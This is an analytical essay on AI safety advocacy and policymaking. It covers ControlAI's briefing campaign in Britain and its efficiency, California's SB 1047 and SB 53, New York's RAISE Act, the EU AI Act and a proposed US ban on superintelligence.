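AI companies and their investors have their own reasons to avoid arguing about AI in public, since Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million. Transformer reports that it aims to support candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who do not. García Martínez notes that the cryptocurrency industry had used the same strategy. Weigel observes that crypto's election advertisements do not try to convince voters that crypto matters, and that gambling companies run advertisements about whatever issues pollsters say voters care about. Advertisements paid for by AI investors may therefore never mention AI.

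Local advertising is more direct but mostly promotes the jobs a project would bring. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, residents received flyers promising hundreds of millions of dollars of investment and well-paid careers if they accepted Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data centre. The flyers addressed worries about the economy but left opponents to raise the issue of water and electricity bills.

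Opponents of the safety groups often call them "doomers". The label implies that their view comes from a gloomy temperament, which lets the speaker avoid answering their argument. It also groups campaigners who want companies to publish safety protocols with those who expect everyone to die. The movement's own slang has made this easier, because AI researchers call their estimates of the chance of catastrophe "p(doom)". Neutral researchers use similar language. Emma Hoes wrote of "sci-fi doom" when she announced the experiments on social media. In the post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a writer who takes the risk seriously called the phrase inappropriate but welcomed the finding.

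The argument about China is a stronger reply to the case for regulation. According to this argument, safety rules slow American companies, China will not slow down in return, and a world in which China leads in AI would be worse than one with fewer rules. Safety groups dispute different steps. Those who want transparency laws say publishing a safety protocol takes a large company very little time. Supporters of chip controls say America can slow China as well as itself. People who fear losing control of AI say that if this happened, it would not matter which country had built the system. PauseAI and FLI have the most at stake in this debate, because a long pause would be hard to defend unless China joined it.

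Polls do not yet show how well the China argument works. Quinnipiac's respondents accepted slower development in exchange for safety standards, but the pollster did not ask whether they would still accept it if China pulled ahead. AP-NORC found that the parties disagree about competition with other countries, which suggests that the argument will persuade some voters much more than others.

President Trump's language on AI risk changed in autumn 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November, according to Reuters, he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Safety groups had wanted a president to speak of guardrails, but they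 can't claim much credit on this evidence, since only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI in late September, five weeks before an election.

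## Briefing lawmakers and placing staff

ControlAI puts much of its effort into meeting politicians privately. Its staff explain why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, then ask the politician to sign a public statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 British politicians had signed, and only about three full-time employees briefed them, according to a comparison of British campaigns by lgonza and a co-author. The campaign is unusually well documented, but most of the figures come from ControlAI or people close to it.

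### From cold contact to signature

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started, so its staff approached politicians they had never met. Staff, usually in pairs, briefed those who replied and asked them to sign. ControlAI then encouraged its supporters to speak publicly and advised them on debates, amendments and bills.

García Martínez reports that 126 of the first 140 introductory briefings were with parliamentarians themselves and 14 with their aides alone. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what a single lawmaker could do about such a large problem. García Martínez has since tried to bring up practical next steps earlier.

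Of the politicians who met with ControlAI and did not already support its campaign, about 48.5% signed after the meeting. This is a high rate, but it leaves out everyone who ignored the first message, and politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who don't. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings. If each was with one new politician, the meetings would have produced about 78 signatures at that rate, so more than a third of the 125 politicians who signed probably did so for other reasons, such as a colleague's recommendation.

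Emails from the public produced few signatures directly. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which the group estimates won five to ten supporters. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about one for every two meetings. But the emails took the group little effort, and some may have made MPs more willing to accept a briefing.

García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. Numbers then rose steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and growth sped up. The published totals suggest this acceleration did not last. The campaign passed 100 supporters around December 2025, after about a year, an average of roughly eight a month. It then gained about five a month until May. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026) still put the total at "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized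 as a national and global security threat?* The easiest politicians to persuade may have already signed, or ControlAI may have moved on from collecting signatures to promoting a bill.

### Was the campaign exceptionally efficient?

lgonza and the co-author conclude that the campaign was among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British political history, and recommend giving ControlAI more money. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and counts some of its staff among its founders. They disclose this, say that ControlAI could comment on their draft, and invite criticism.

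They chose eight other campaigns for variety, and describe all of them as well known and relatively successful. To their credit, comparing ControlAI with successful campaigns makes the test harder. But they give no rule for choosing among the many successful campaigns in Britain, and several of those they chose had different aims from ControlAI. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of MPs organising themselves.

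Three of the campaigns are more useful comparisons. Zero Hour asks parliamentarians to back a climate and nature bill. The People's Pledge campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask called for a binding climate law. Dividing the number of signatories by the years of full-time work that went into parliamentary outreach gives a rough measure of efficiency. For ControlAI, three people worked for 16 months:

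125 ÷ (3 × 16/12) = 125 ÷ 4 ≈ 31 signatories per staff-year

| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Parliamentary staff-years | Signatories per staff-year | MPs per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 4 | 31 | 12 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5–11 | 22–45 | 17–35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 | 17–29 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 35–70 | 6–12 | 6–12 |

ControlAI's 31 falls within Zero Hour's range, so the figures don't show that ControlAI was more efficient. It was faster overall, gaining about 94 signatories a year to Zero Hour's 45. But only 93 of ControlAI's 125 signatories sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI and Zero Hour each gained about 35 MPs a year, while the People's Pledge gained 87.

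The claim that ControlAI reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians has a similar problem. The figure seems to come from dividing all 125 signatories by the roughly 1,400 members of the two Houses at Westminster, but only 93 of the signatories sit there, or 6.6% of the members.

ControlAI's figure also depends on the start date. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, but the comparison begins in December. Counting the roughly three extra months would reduce the figure from 31 to about 26, though systematic briefing did not begin until November.

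But ControlAI lacked some advantages that the other campaigns had. Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters, and the People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, sympathetic newspapers and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. Neither had to explain its subject from scratch. When ControlAI began, US Representative Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world known to have signed a statement about extinction from AI. Getting about 46 MPs to discuss such an unfamiliar danger may well have been harder than getting as many to support climate action.

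ControlAI's campaign was therefore fast and cheap by British standards, but probably not exceptional. The ratio is also a poor guide to influence. The Big Ask has the worst ratio in the table, yet 64% of MPs supported it, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008.

### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

Signing ControlAI's statement carried some risk of ridicule because it mentions extinction, but the request was otherwise modest. The statement's only policy is that Britain should deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) points out that this promise came from the Labour Party's manifesto, so a Labour MP who signed was supporting party policy. lgonza and the co-author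 still rate the request as high, the same rating they give Zero Hour's request to support a specific bill.

The statement does not mention a ban on superintelligence, which is ControlAI's main aim. In a Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who supports ControlAI's campaign, said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed it, then listed a ban and a licensing system among its proposals. A listener could easily have concluded that all those parliamentarians had agreed to both.

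Some supporters also want things that ControlAI does not emphasise. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who promotes the campaign, told Ahmed that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities, as well as official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat.

A letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September 2026 is a better measure of support for a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They asked Burnham to support a bill banning superintelligence and to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The letter had fewer signatories from Westminster than the milder statement, which 93 had signed by May, but the number is substantial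 for a much more specific demand.

### From signatures to legislation

The first parliamentary results were two short debates in the House of Lords. In the first, on 8 January 2026, a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened the second on 29 January by asking about plans for an international moratorium. He and Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI for its support.

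In the second debate, also transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), peers discussed a moratorium but did not agree on one. Ten peers spoke before the minister replied, and about half supported it. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but impossible in the short term because of President Trump's opposition. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, called it unenforceable and wanted consultation on giving the AI Security Institute legal powers to test models. Lord Markham feared that a one-sided pause would help North Korea or terrorists build superintelligence first. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, praised the institute and declined to speculate about new laws.

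ControlAI's supporters next tried to change a government bill on cyber security. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment, New Clause 12 (NC12), which he had drafted with ControlAI's input. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the amendment's text.

NC12 would have let ministers create a power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. They could use it only if they had reasonable grounds to believe three things:

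- something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this;
- the result could be catastrophic, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption to essential services.

Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse shutdowns. Ministers would have had to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days and report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligence.

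This last part tells ministers to consider AI that can threaten national security and escape human oversight, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes this as a definition of superintelligence, possibly the first in any law, but the text only gives superintelligence as an example of a dangerous system and doesn't say exactly what it is.

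MPs considered the amendment in a Commons debate on 16 June. In November, a Commons committee still listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt the use of AI systems among the gaps in British law.

Sobel went further on 8 September by introducing the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It would ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain, restrict work that could lead to it, and require the government to seek a global ban. Offenders could face large fines or prison. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill covers AI that could seriously damage British security because it can overpower or evade human authorities.

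The bill had little chance of becoming law because Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills get so little parliamentary time that they rarely pass without the government's support. The government immediately rejected the ban but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Parliament scheduled the next debate on the bill for 13 November.

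Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying helps explain the progress and limits of this work. ControlAI gave Sobel, who already agreed with it, legal drafting that few MPs' offices could afford. But Sobel did not control the parliamentary timetable, and the ministers who did were unconvinced. At the Labour Party conference in September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary infrastructure and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading AI model there. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may bring a civil lawsuit against developers who train a model on unlicensed material, but the law does not forbid developers to train models.

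### Britain's change of tone in November 2026

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which identified the gap in shutdown powers, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It found ten gaps in Britain's protections against dangerous AI. Developers did not have to report serious incidents, for example, and the AI Security Institute depended on companies' cooperation to test new models before release. The committee called for targeted laws and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

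Twelve days later Burnham told senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the government's four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put the subject at the top of the G20's agenda.

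This was much closer to ControlAI's position than anything the government had said in January. The September letter had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency for AI safety, and he did. But the four principles do not include a ban, and there are other good explanations for the change.

In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham cited the AI Security Institute, the heads of AI companies and other world leaders. The institute had just warned him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham also said that Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

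He did not name ControlAI, but that is weak evidence against its influence. Prime ministers seldom thank campaign groups, and Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in 2023 without naming the Center for AI Safety. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by February 2026, but Keir Starmer was prime minister then. The group most plausibly contributed by making more MPs familiar with the issue before the warnings and attacks of the autumn, though the policy might well have been the same without it.

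### Briefings in Canada and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method abroad with even fewer people. One employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, more than three times as many meetings per person as the British team held. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. These figures measure access, which does not guarantee a law or even a group's survival. The Center for AI Policy held hundreds of meetings in Washington before it closed.

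ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, writes that its work in Canada led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses listed in Andrea (2026) include two from ControlAI, two from the Future of Life Institute and one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement, also testified.

Hearings put arguments on the public record and let legislators question them. But these witnesses largely agree that superintelligence could be catastrophic, and several work for groups that want to stop it. If Canadian MPs heard mainly from them, they may have overestimated how much experts agree. Minutes showing how the committee chose its witnesses would help show whether ControlAI caused the hearings or supplied speakers for an inquiry MPs already wanted.

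### Who gets to see ministers

ControlAI concentrated on ordinary MPs and peers, while AI companies were meeting ministers. lgonza and a co-author searched official disclosures from October 2024 to December 2025 and found at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The technology department alone accounted for 314 of the industry's meetings and none of ControlAI's. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for all non-industry voices combined.

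The comparison exaggerates the imbalance in some ways. The figure of 530 covers more than 50 organisations, whereas ControlAI is one. Ministers also have good reasons to meet AI companies about data centres, jobs or buying software for hospitals, and many of the meetings may have had nothing to do with safety rules. ControlAI's 160 or so meetings with parliamentarians don't appear in these records, because MPs do not have to disclose them.

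In other ways the records understate the industry's access. They leave out informal conversations and meetings with ministers' political advisers. Twelve AI organisations also used outside lobbying firms. Meta, Microsoft and Google each used two or three, while ControlAI used none.

The numbers are larger in Washington. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI in 2024, including 18 for OpenAI. These companies also lobby on taxes, competition law and many other subjects. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, counted more than 3,400 people lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, over twice as many as the year before. That total includes lobbyists for banks, hospitals, universities and others that use AI, so it doesn't measure opposition to safety rules.

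A small group can't get as many meetings. It may not need them, since the study of 98 American lobbying issues found that resources explained little of who won. But in Britain the government controls most of Parliament's time, so a group that rarely meets ministers has to hope that enough backbenchers will press them. ControlAI has tried this in Britain for two years and has not yet won a binding rule.

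### Stories or expert information

Advocates also have to decide what to say once a legislator is listening. Many assume that a technical subject calls for facts and expert analysis. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested this assumption in a field experiment on more than 7,000 American state legislators, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023).

Researchers worked with The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, to email legislators about AI policy. They randomly assigned each legislator to receive a story, expert information, or a control email with neither, then recorded who followed the links or signed up for an online seminar. Stories attracted about as much engagement as expert information, and both attracted more than the control email.

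This is encouraging for small groups, since a good story costs less to produce than original research. Their opponents benefit equally, because they can tell stories about start-ups that regulation has ruined. The experiment shows how to get legislators' attention but not how to win their votes, since opening a link takes a few seconds and commits them to nothing.

Its main advantage over the evidence from Britain is random assignment. ControlAI could do something similar in a new country by choosing at random which half of the legislators to contact first. If those legislators later asked more questions about superintelligence or supported more safety amendments than the others, the briefings would be the likely cause. Supporters in the first half might persuade colleagues in the other half, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

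### Fellowships inside government

Some organisations also help specialists work inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, recruits people who understand AI and other new technologies, teaches them how policy works, and funds their placements in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow in Congress might prepare questions for a hearing, explain a technical report or help draft a bill.

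Congressional offices accept this help because they have few technical staff and small budgets. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress under similar arrangements since 1973. For people who worry about AI, a fellowship has an advantage over a briefing because a lobbyist may get an hour with an aide, while a fellow works beside the aide for months and may later take a permanent job in government.

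Critics object to Horizon's fellowship programme, which *Politico* reported on in 2023. Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the programme, had ties to leading AI companies and cared particularly about catastrophic risks. Critics therefore feared that fellows would steer Congress towards those risks and away from present harms, or towards licensing rules that the biggest companies could afford more easily than their rivals. Voters might also never learn who was paying these congressional advisers.

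Horizon replied that it does not promote particular policies, and that fellows work for the offices that choose them. This reasonably answers the charge that a donor gives fellows instructions, but it answers the worry about selection less well, because a programme can influence policy through the people it recruits even if it never tells them what to think. Researchers could test for this by comparing the bills and hearing questions of offices that hosted a fellow with those of similar offices that applied for a fellow but didn't get one.

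Companies also fund placements. In January 2026 the British government announced a group of AI fellows who would spend a year building software for public services, with $1 million from Meta. These fellows build tools rather than advise on regulation, so the conflict of interest is less direct than it would be in a minister's policy team. Publishing who pays each fellow would help in both cases. Offices could also keep fellows out of decisions that affect their funders, but in a small congressional team the fellow may be the only person who understands the technology.

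## Drafting and passing laws

ControlAI's British bill stalled because the government did not want it. Groups in California have used a similar method to get laws passed. By custom, an outside organisation can "sponsor" a bill in California. The sponsor brings a legislator the idea, often with a first draft, then finds witnesses, recruits allies, answers objections and helps to negotiate amendments. This resembles the help that Hall and Deardorff describe, and it requires a legislator who already shares the group's goal. California's legislature publishes the sponsors' names, so their role is easier to check than a lobbyist's in Washington or London.

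### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The bill proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which probably gave people with little interest in catastrophic risk a reason to support it.

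The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 mathematical operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack costing at least $500 million, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

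If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

During the campaign for the bill, Sen. Scott Wiener's office publicised support from the famous scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, addressed sceptics by telling KQED that people could support the bill without finding it plausible that AI would kill everyone.

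The opposition was much larger. Fortune (2024) named the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator among the critics, and reported that Y Combinator's chief executive had mocked the supporters' links to effective altruism. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a list of opponents from the industry group Chamber of Progress, includes the California Chamber of Commerce and a national association of advertisers. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, told KQED that start-ups would have to hire lawyers and auditors to guard against hypothetical risks. Few start-ups could spend $100 million on training one model, so this objection applied mainly to those that hoped to grow or that built on a larger company's model.

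Open-source developers had a better argument. Anyone can download and modify an open model, so its developer can't control what happens to it. A company that might be held responsible for other people's misuse could decide not to release its models openly. In a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opponents added that safety researchers themselves depend on open models.

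The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee replied in an analysis that downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch and that the bill created no licensing system. This answered the fear about shutdowns but not the one about liability, because developers would still have had to consider what others might do with their models.

Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly in response to Anthropic. The amended bill no longer allowed the attorney general to seek penalties for careless safety practices before harm had occurred or become imminent. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress from California still opposed it.

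Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. In their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors called the veto a setback but said the bill had put AI safety at the forefront of a national movement. They had won attention and access and persuaded a legislature to defy much of the technology industry, but they had not secured a binding rule.

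### How SB 53 succeeded

Newsom was still open to some regulation. He asked a group of experts, co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, to advise on the most advanced models. In their final report, published in June 2025, the experts recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, which at first contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protection, two of the least disputed parts of SB 1047. In July he added duties to publish safety information and report incidents. Encode AI (2025) said in a press release that the new provisions drew on the experts' recommendations. The final text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), also cites the experts' report. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had commissioned.

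The California Legislature (2025) names Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project as the bill's "source". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was no longer a sponsor. The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
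|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100M | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500M |
| Before training | Safety plan, security and a shutdown capability | No such duties |
| Before release | Assess the risk, and hold the model back if it is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model |
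| Safety framework | Publish it, with sensitive parts removed | Publish it, with sensitive parts removed, and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None, but the company must say how far it used outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety |
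| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computing costs, or 30% for repeat offences | $1M per violation |

The most important provision lost was the duty to withhold a dangerous model. If a developer's tests showed that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, SB 1047 would have barred the developer from releasing it until the risk had been reduced to a reasonable level. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a summary of its assessment and follow its own safety framework, so it can still release the model if that framework permits it.

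SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a penalty if a large developer breaks the promises in its framework. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the change and explains why.

The sponsors also had to give way in the final weeks. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a bill that protected contractors and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's later analysis lists the concessions that followed:

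- Contractors lost their protection.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models that they used only internally, though they still had to give the state confidential summaries.
- Some kinds of incident counted only if they caused actual harm.
- Cities and counties could not pass their own rules for the most advanced models.

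A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the top category. The penalty alone is unlikely to deter a company, although the publicity might.

### Who deserves the credit for SB 53

SB 53 became binding law, the highest level of influence. 80,000 Hours considers advocates crucial to it, and the official record supports part of that view. Advocates helped produce the text, kept working on the issue after losing on SB 1047, and had a revised bill ready when the experts published their report. They also influenced the process indirectly, since Newsom might never have asked for the report if SB 1047 had not reached his desk.

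But Wiener chose to spend two years on the subject, and Newsom largely determined what could pass. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that earlier proposals would have required a kill switch and outside audits, but the final law requires neither. The companies also mattered, because Anthropic supported SB 53 and many leading developers had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. The law therefore mostly required them to keep doing what they had already said they would do.

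The advocates probably brought the law forward and made it more detailed, but they had much less influence over how strict it was. To test this, historians could compare the sponsors' private drafts with the final text and ask Newsom's staff what they would have proposed without SB 1047.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under the main safety rules. Outsiders can read the published frameworks but not the confidential risk summaries. Starting in 2027, the office must publish anonymised information about incidents each year. Until then, it will be hard to tell from the number of new frameworks on company websites whether anyone has become safer.

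In September 2026, Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). Outside checks were among the demands that the sponsors of SB 53 had failed to get into that bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York Governor Kathy Hochul used SB 53 to narrow a stricter bill in her state.

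New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Its main authors were Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and state senator Andrew Gounardes. Like the central rule of SB 1047, the bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

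Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations" that lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Eight days before she signed, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. His order may have made a law that matched California's seem safer.

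The final version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, has no ban on releasing dangerous models, and the maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million. The original bill covered companies based on the cost of the computing they used in training, but National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the agreed changes replaced this test with a $500 million revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the safety frameworks and transparency reports the act requires are identical to California's.

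New York kept some terms that are stricter than California's. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. Advocates could use this process to strengthen the law, but companies could also use it to seek weaker requirements after the public has stopped paying attention.

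The RAISE Act is binding, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so nobody has had to obey it yet. Credit is also harder to assign than in California, because New York's bill records do not list outside sponsors in the same way. Bores has a computer science degree and needed less technical help than most legislators. The groups behind SB 53 can claim some indirect credit, because New York adopted so much of that bill's text. But Hochul adopted it to remove stronger rules that advocates had supported, so the shared wording is evidence of a defeat for advocates as well as of their influence.

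### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly according to how it was used. For example, software for screening job applicants had to meet strict requirements because a mistake could keep someone from getting a job. The proposal had no specific requirements for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as writing code and answering medical questions.

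Businesses and civil society groups disagreed less about the Act than the later fights might suggest. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2024), by the political scientists Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith, analysed responses to the EU's public consultations on AI. Every type of organisation expressed some concern about AI and supported some form of regulation. Businesses were less worried than the others and preferred looser rules, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. These were public positions, so they don't show what companies asked for in private or who got their way.

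The Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued from 2021 that the Act had to cover general-purpose systems. Otherwise, it said, a small company using such a model to screen job applicants would carry the legal burden, although only the model's developer could fix many of its faults. French negotiators proposed duties for general-purpose systems in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT can't have prompted the proposal, though it surely helped the idea survive. FLI may have contributed, but others made the same argument, and the timing alone doesn't show whose advice the negotiators followed.

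Companies lobbied against stricter versions of the EU's AI Act. *TIME* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and suggested codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising AI companies, wanted lighter rules. This fits Tallberg and colleagues' finding that a stronger industry goes with wider disagreement, although they studied organisations, not governments.

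The final deal, reached in December 2023, gave something to each side. Advocates got binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate their models' safety, act to reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation in California.

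Companies kept the law from automatically classifying every general-purpose model as high-risk, and they won exemptions for many open models. They also helped shape a code of practice on how developers can comply. Most of the large American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Executives of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The delay would hurt the AI ethics groups more than the safety groups, because the high-risk rules deal with discrimination and other harms AI already causes.

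Europe's rules for general-purpose models are stronger than California's, and safety groups worked on them for longer. But hundreds of organisations, 27 governments and the European Parliament took part in the negotiations, so FLI's share of the credit is much less certain than that of the three sponsors of SB 53.

### A ban in the US Congress

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It goes much further than the state laws and would do four main things:

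- permanently ban superintelligence;
- pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules;
- require the department's approval before companies deploy advanced systems;
- make it US policy to seek an international ban.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms humans in most mental tasks or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses a broader definition that includes systems that match humans across a wide range of tasks, which many researchers would call artificial general intelligence.

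The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It would start immediately and end only when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A government that opposed AI could therefore prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

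### Who was behind the ban

No safety group has a documented role in drafting the bill comparable to the sponsors' role in California. The clearest sign of the movement's influence is in an earlier Sanders bill on data centres. The March 2026 draft published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (2026) quotes FLI's pause letter and its superintelligence statement as reasons for action. This shows that Sanders found FLI's material useful, but the quotations impose no duties. His later bill is also stricter than FLI's statement, because it would impose a permanent ban, while FLI called for a conditional one.

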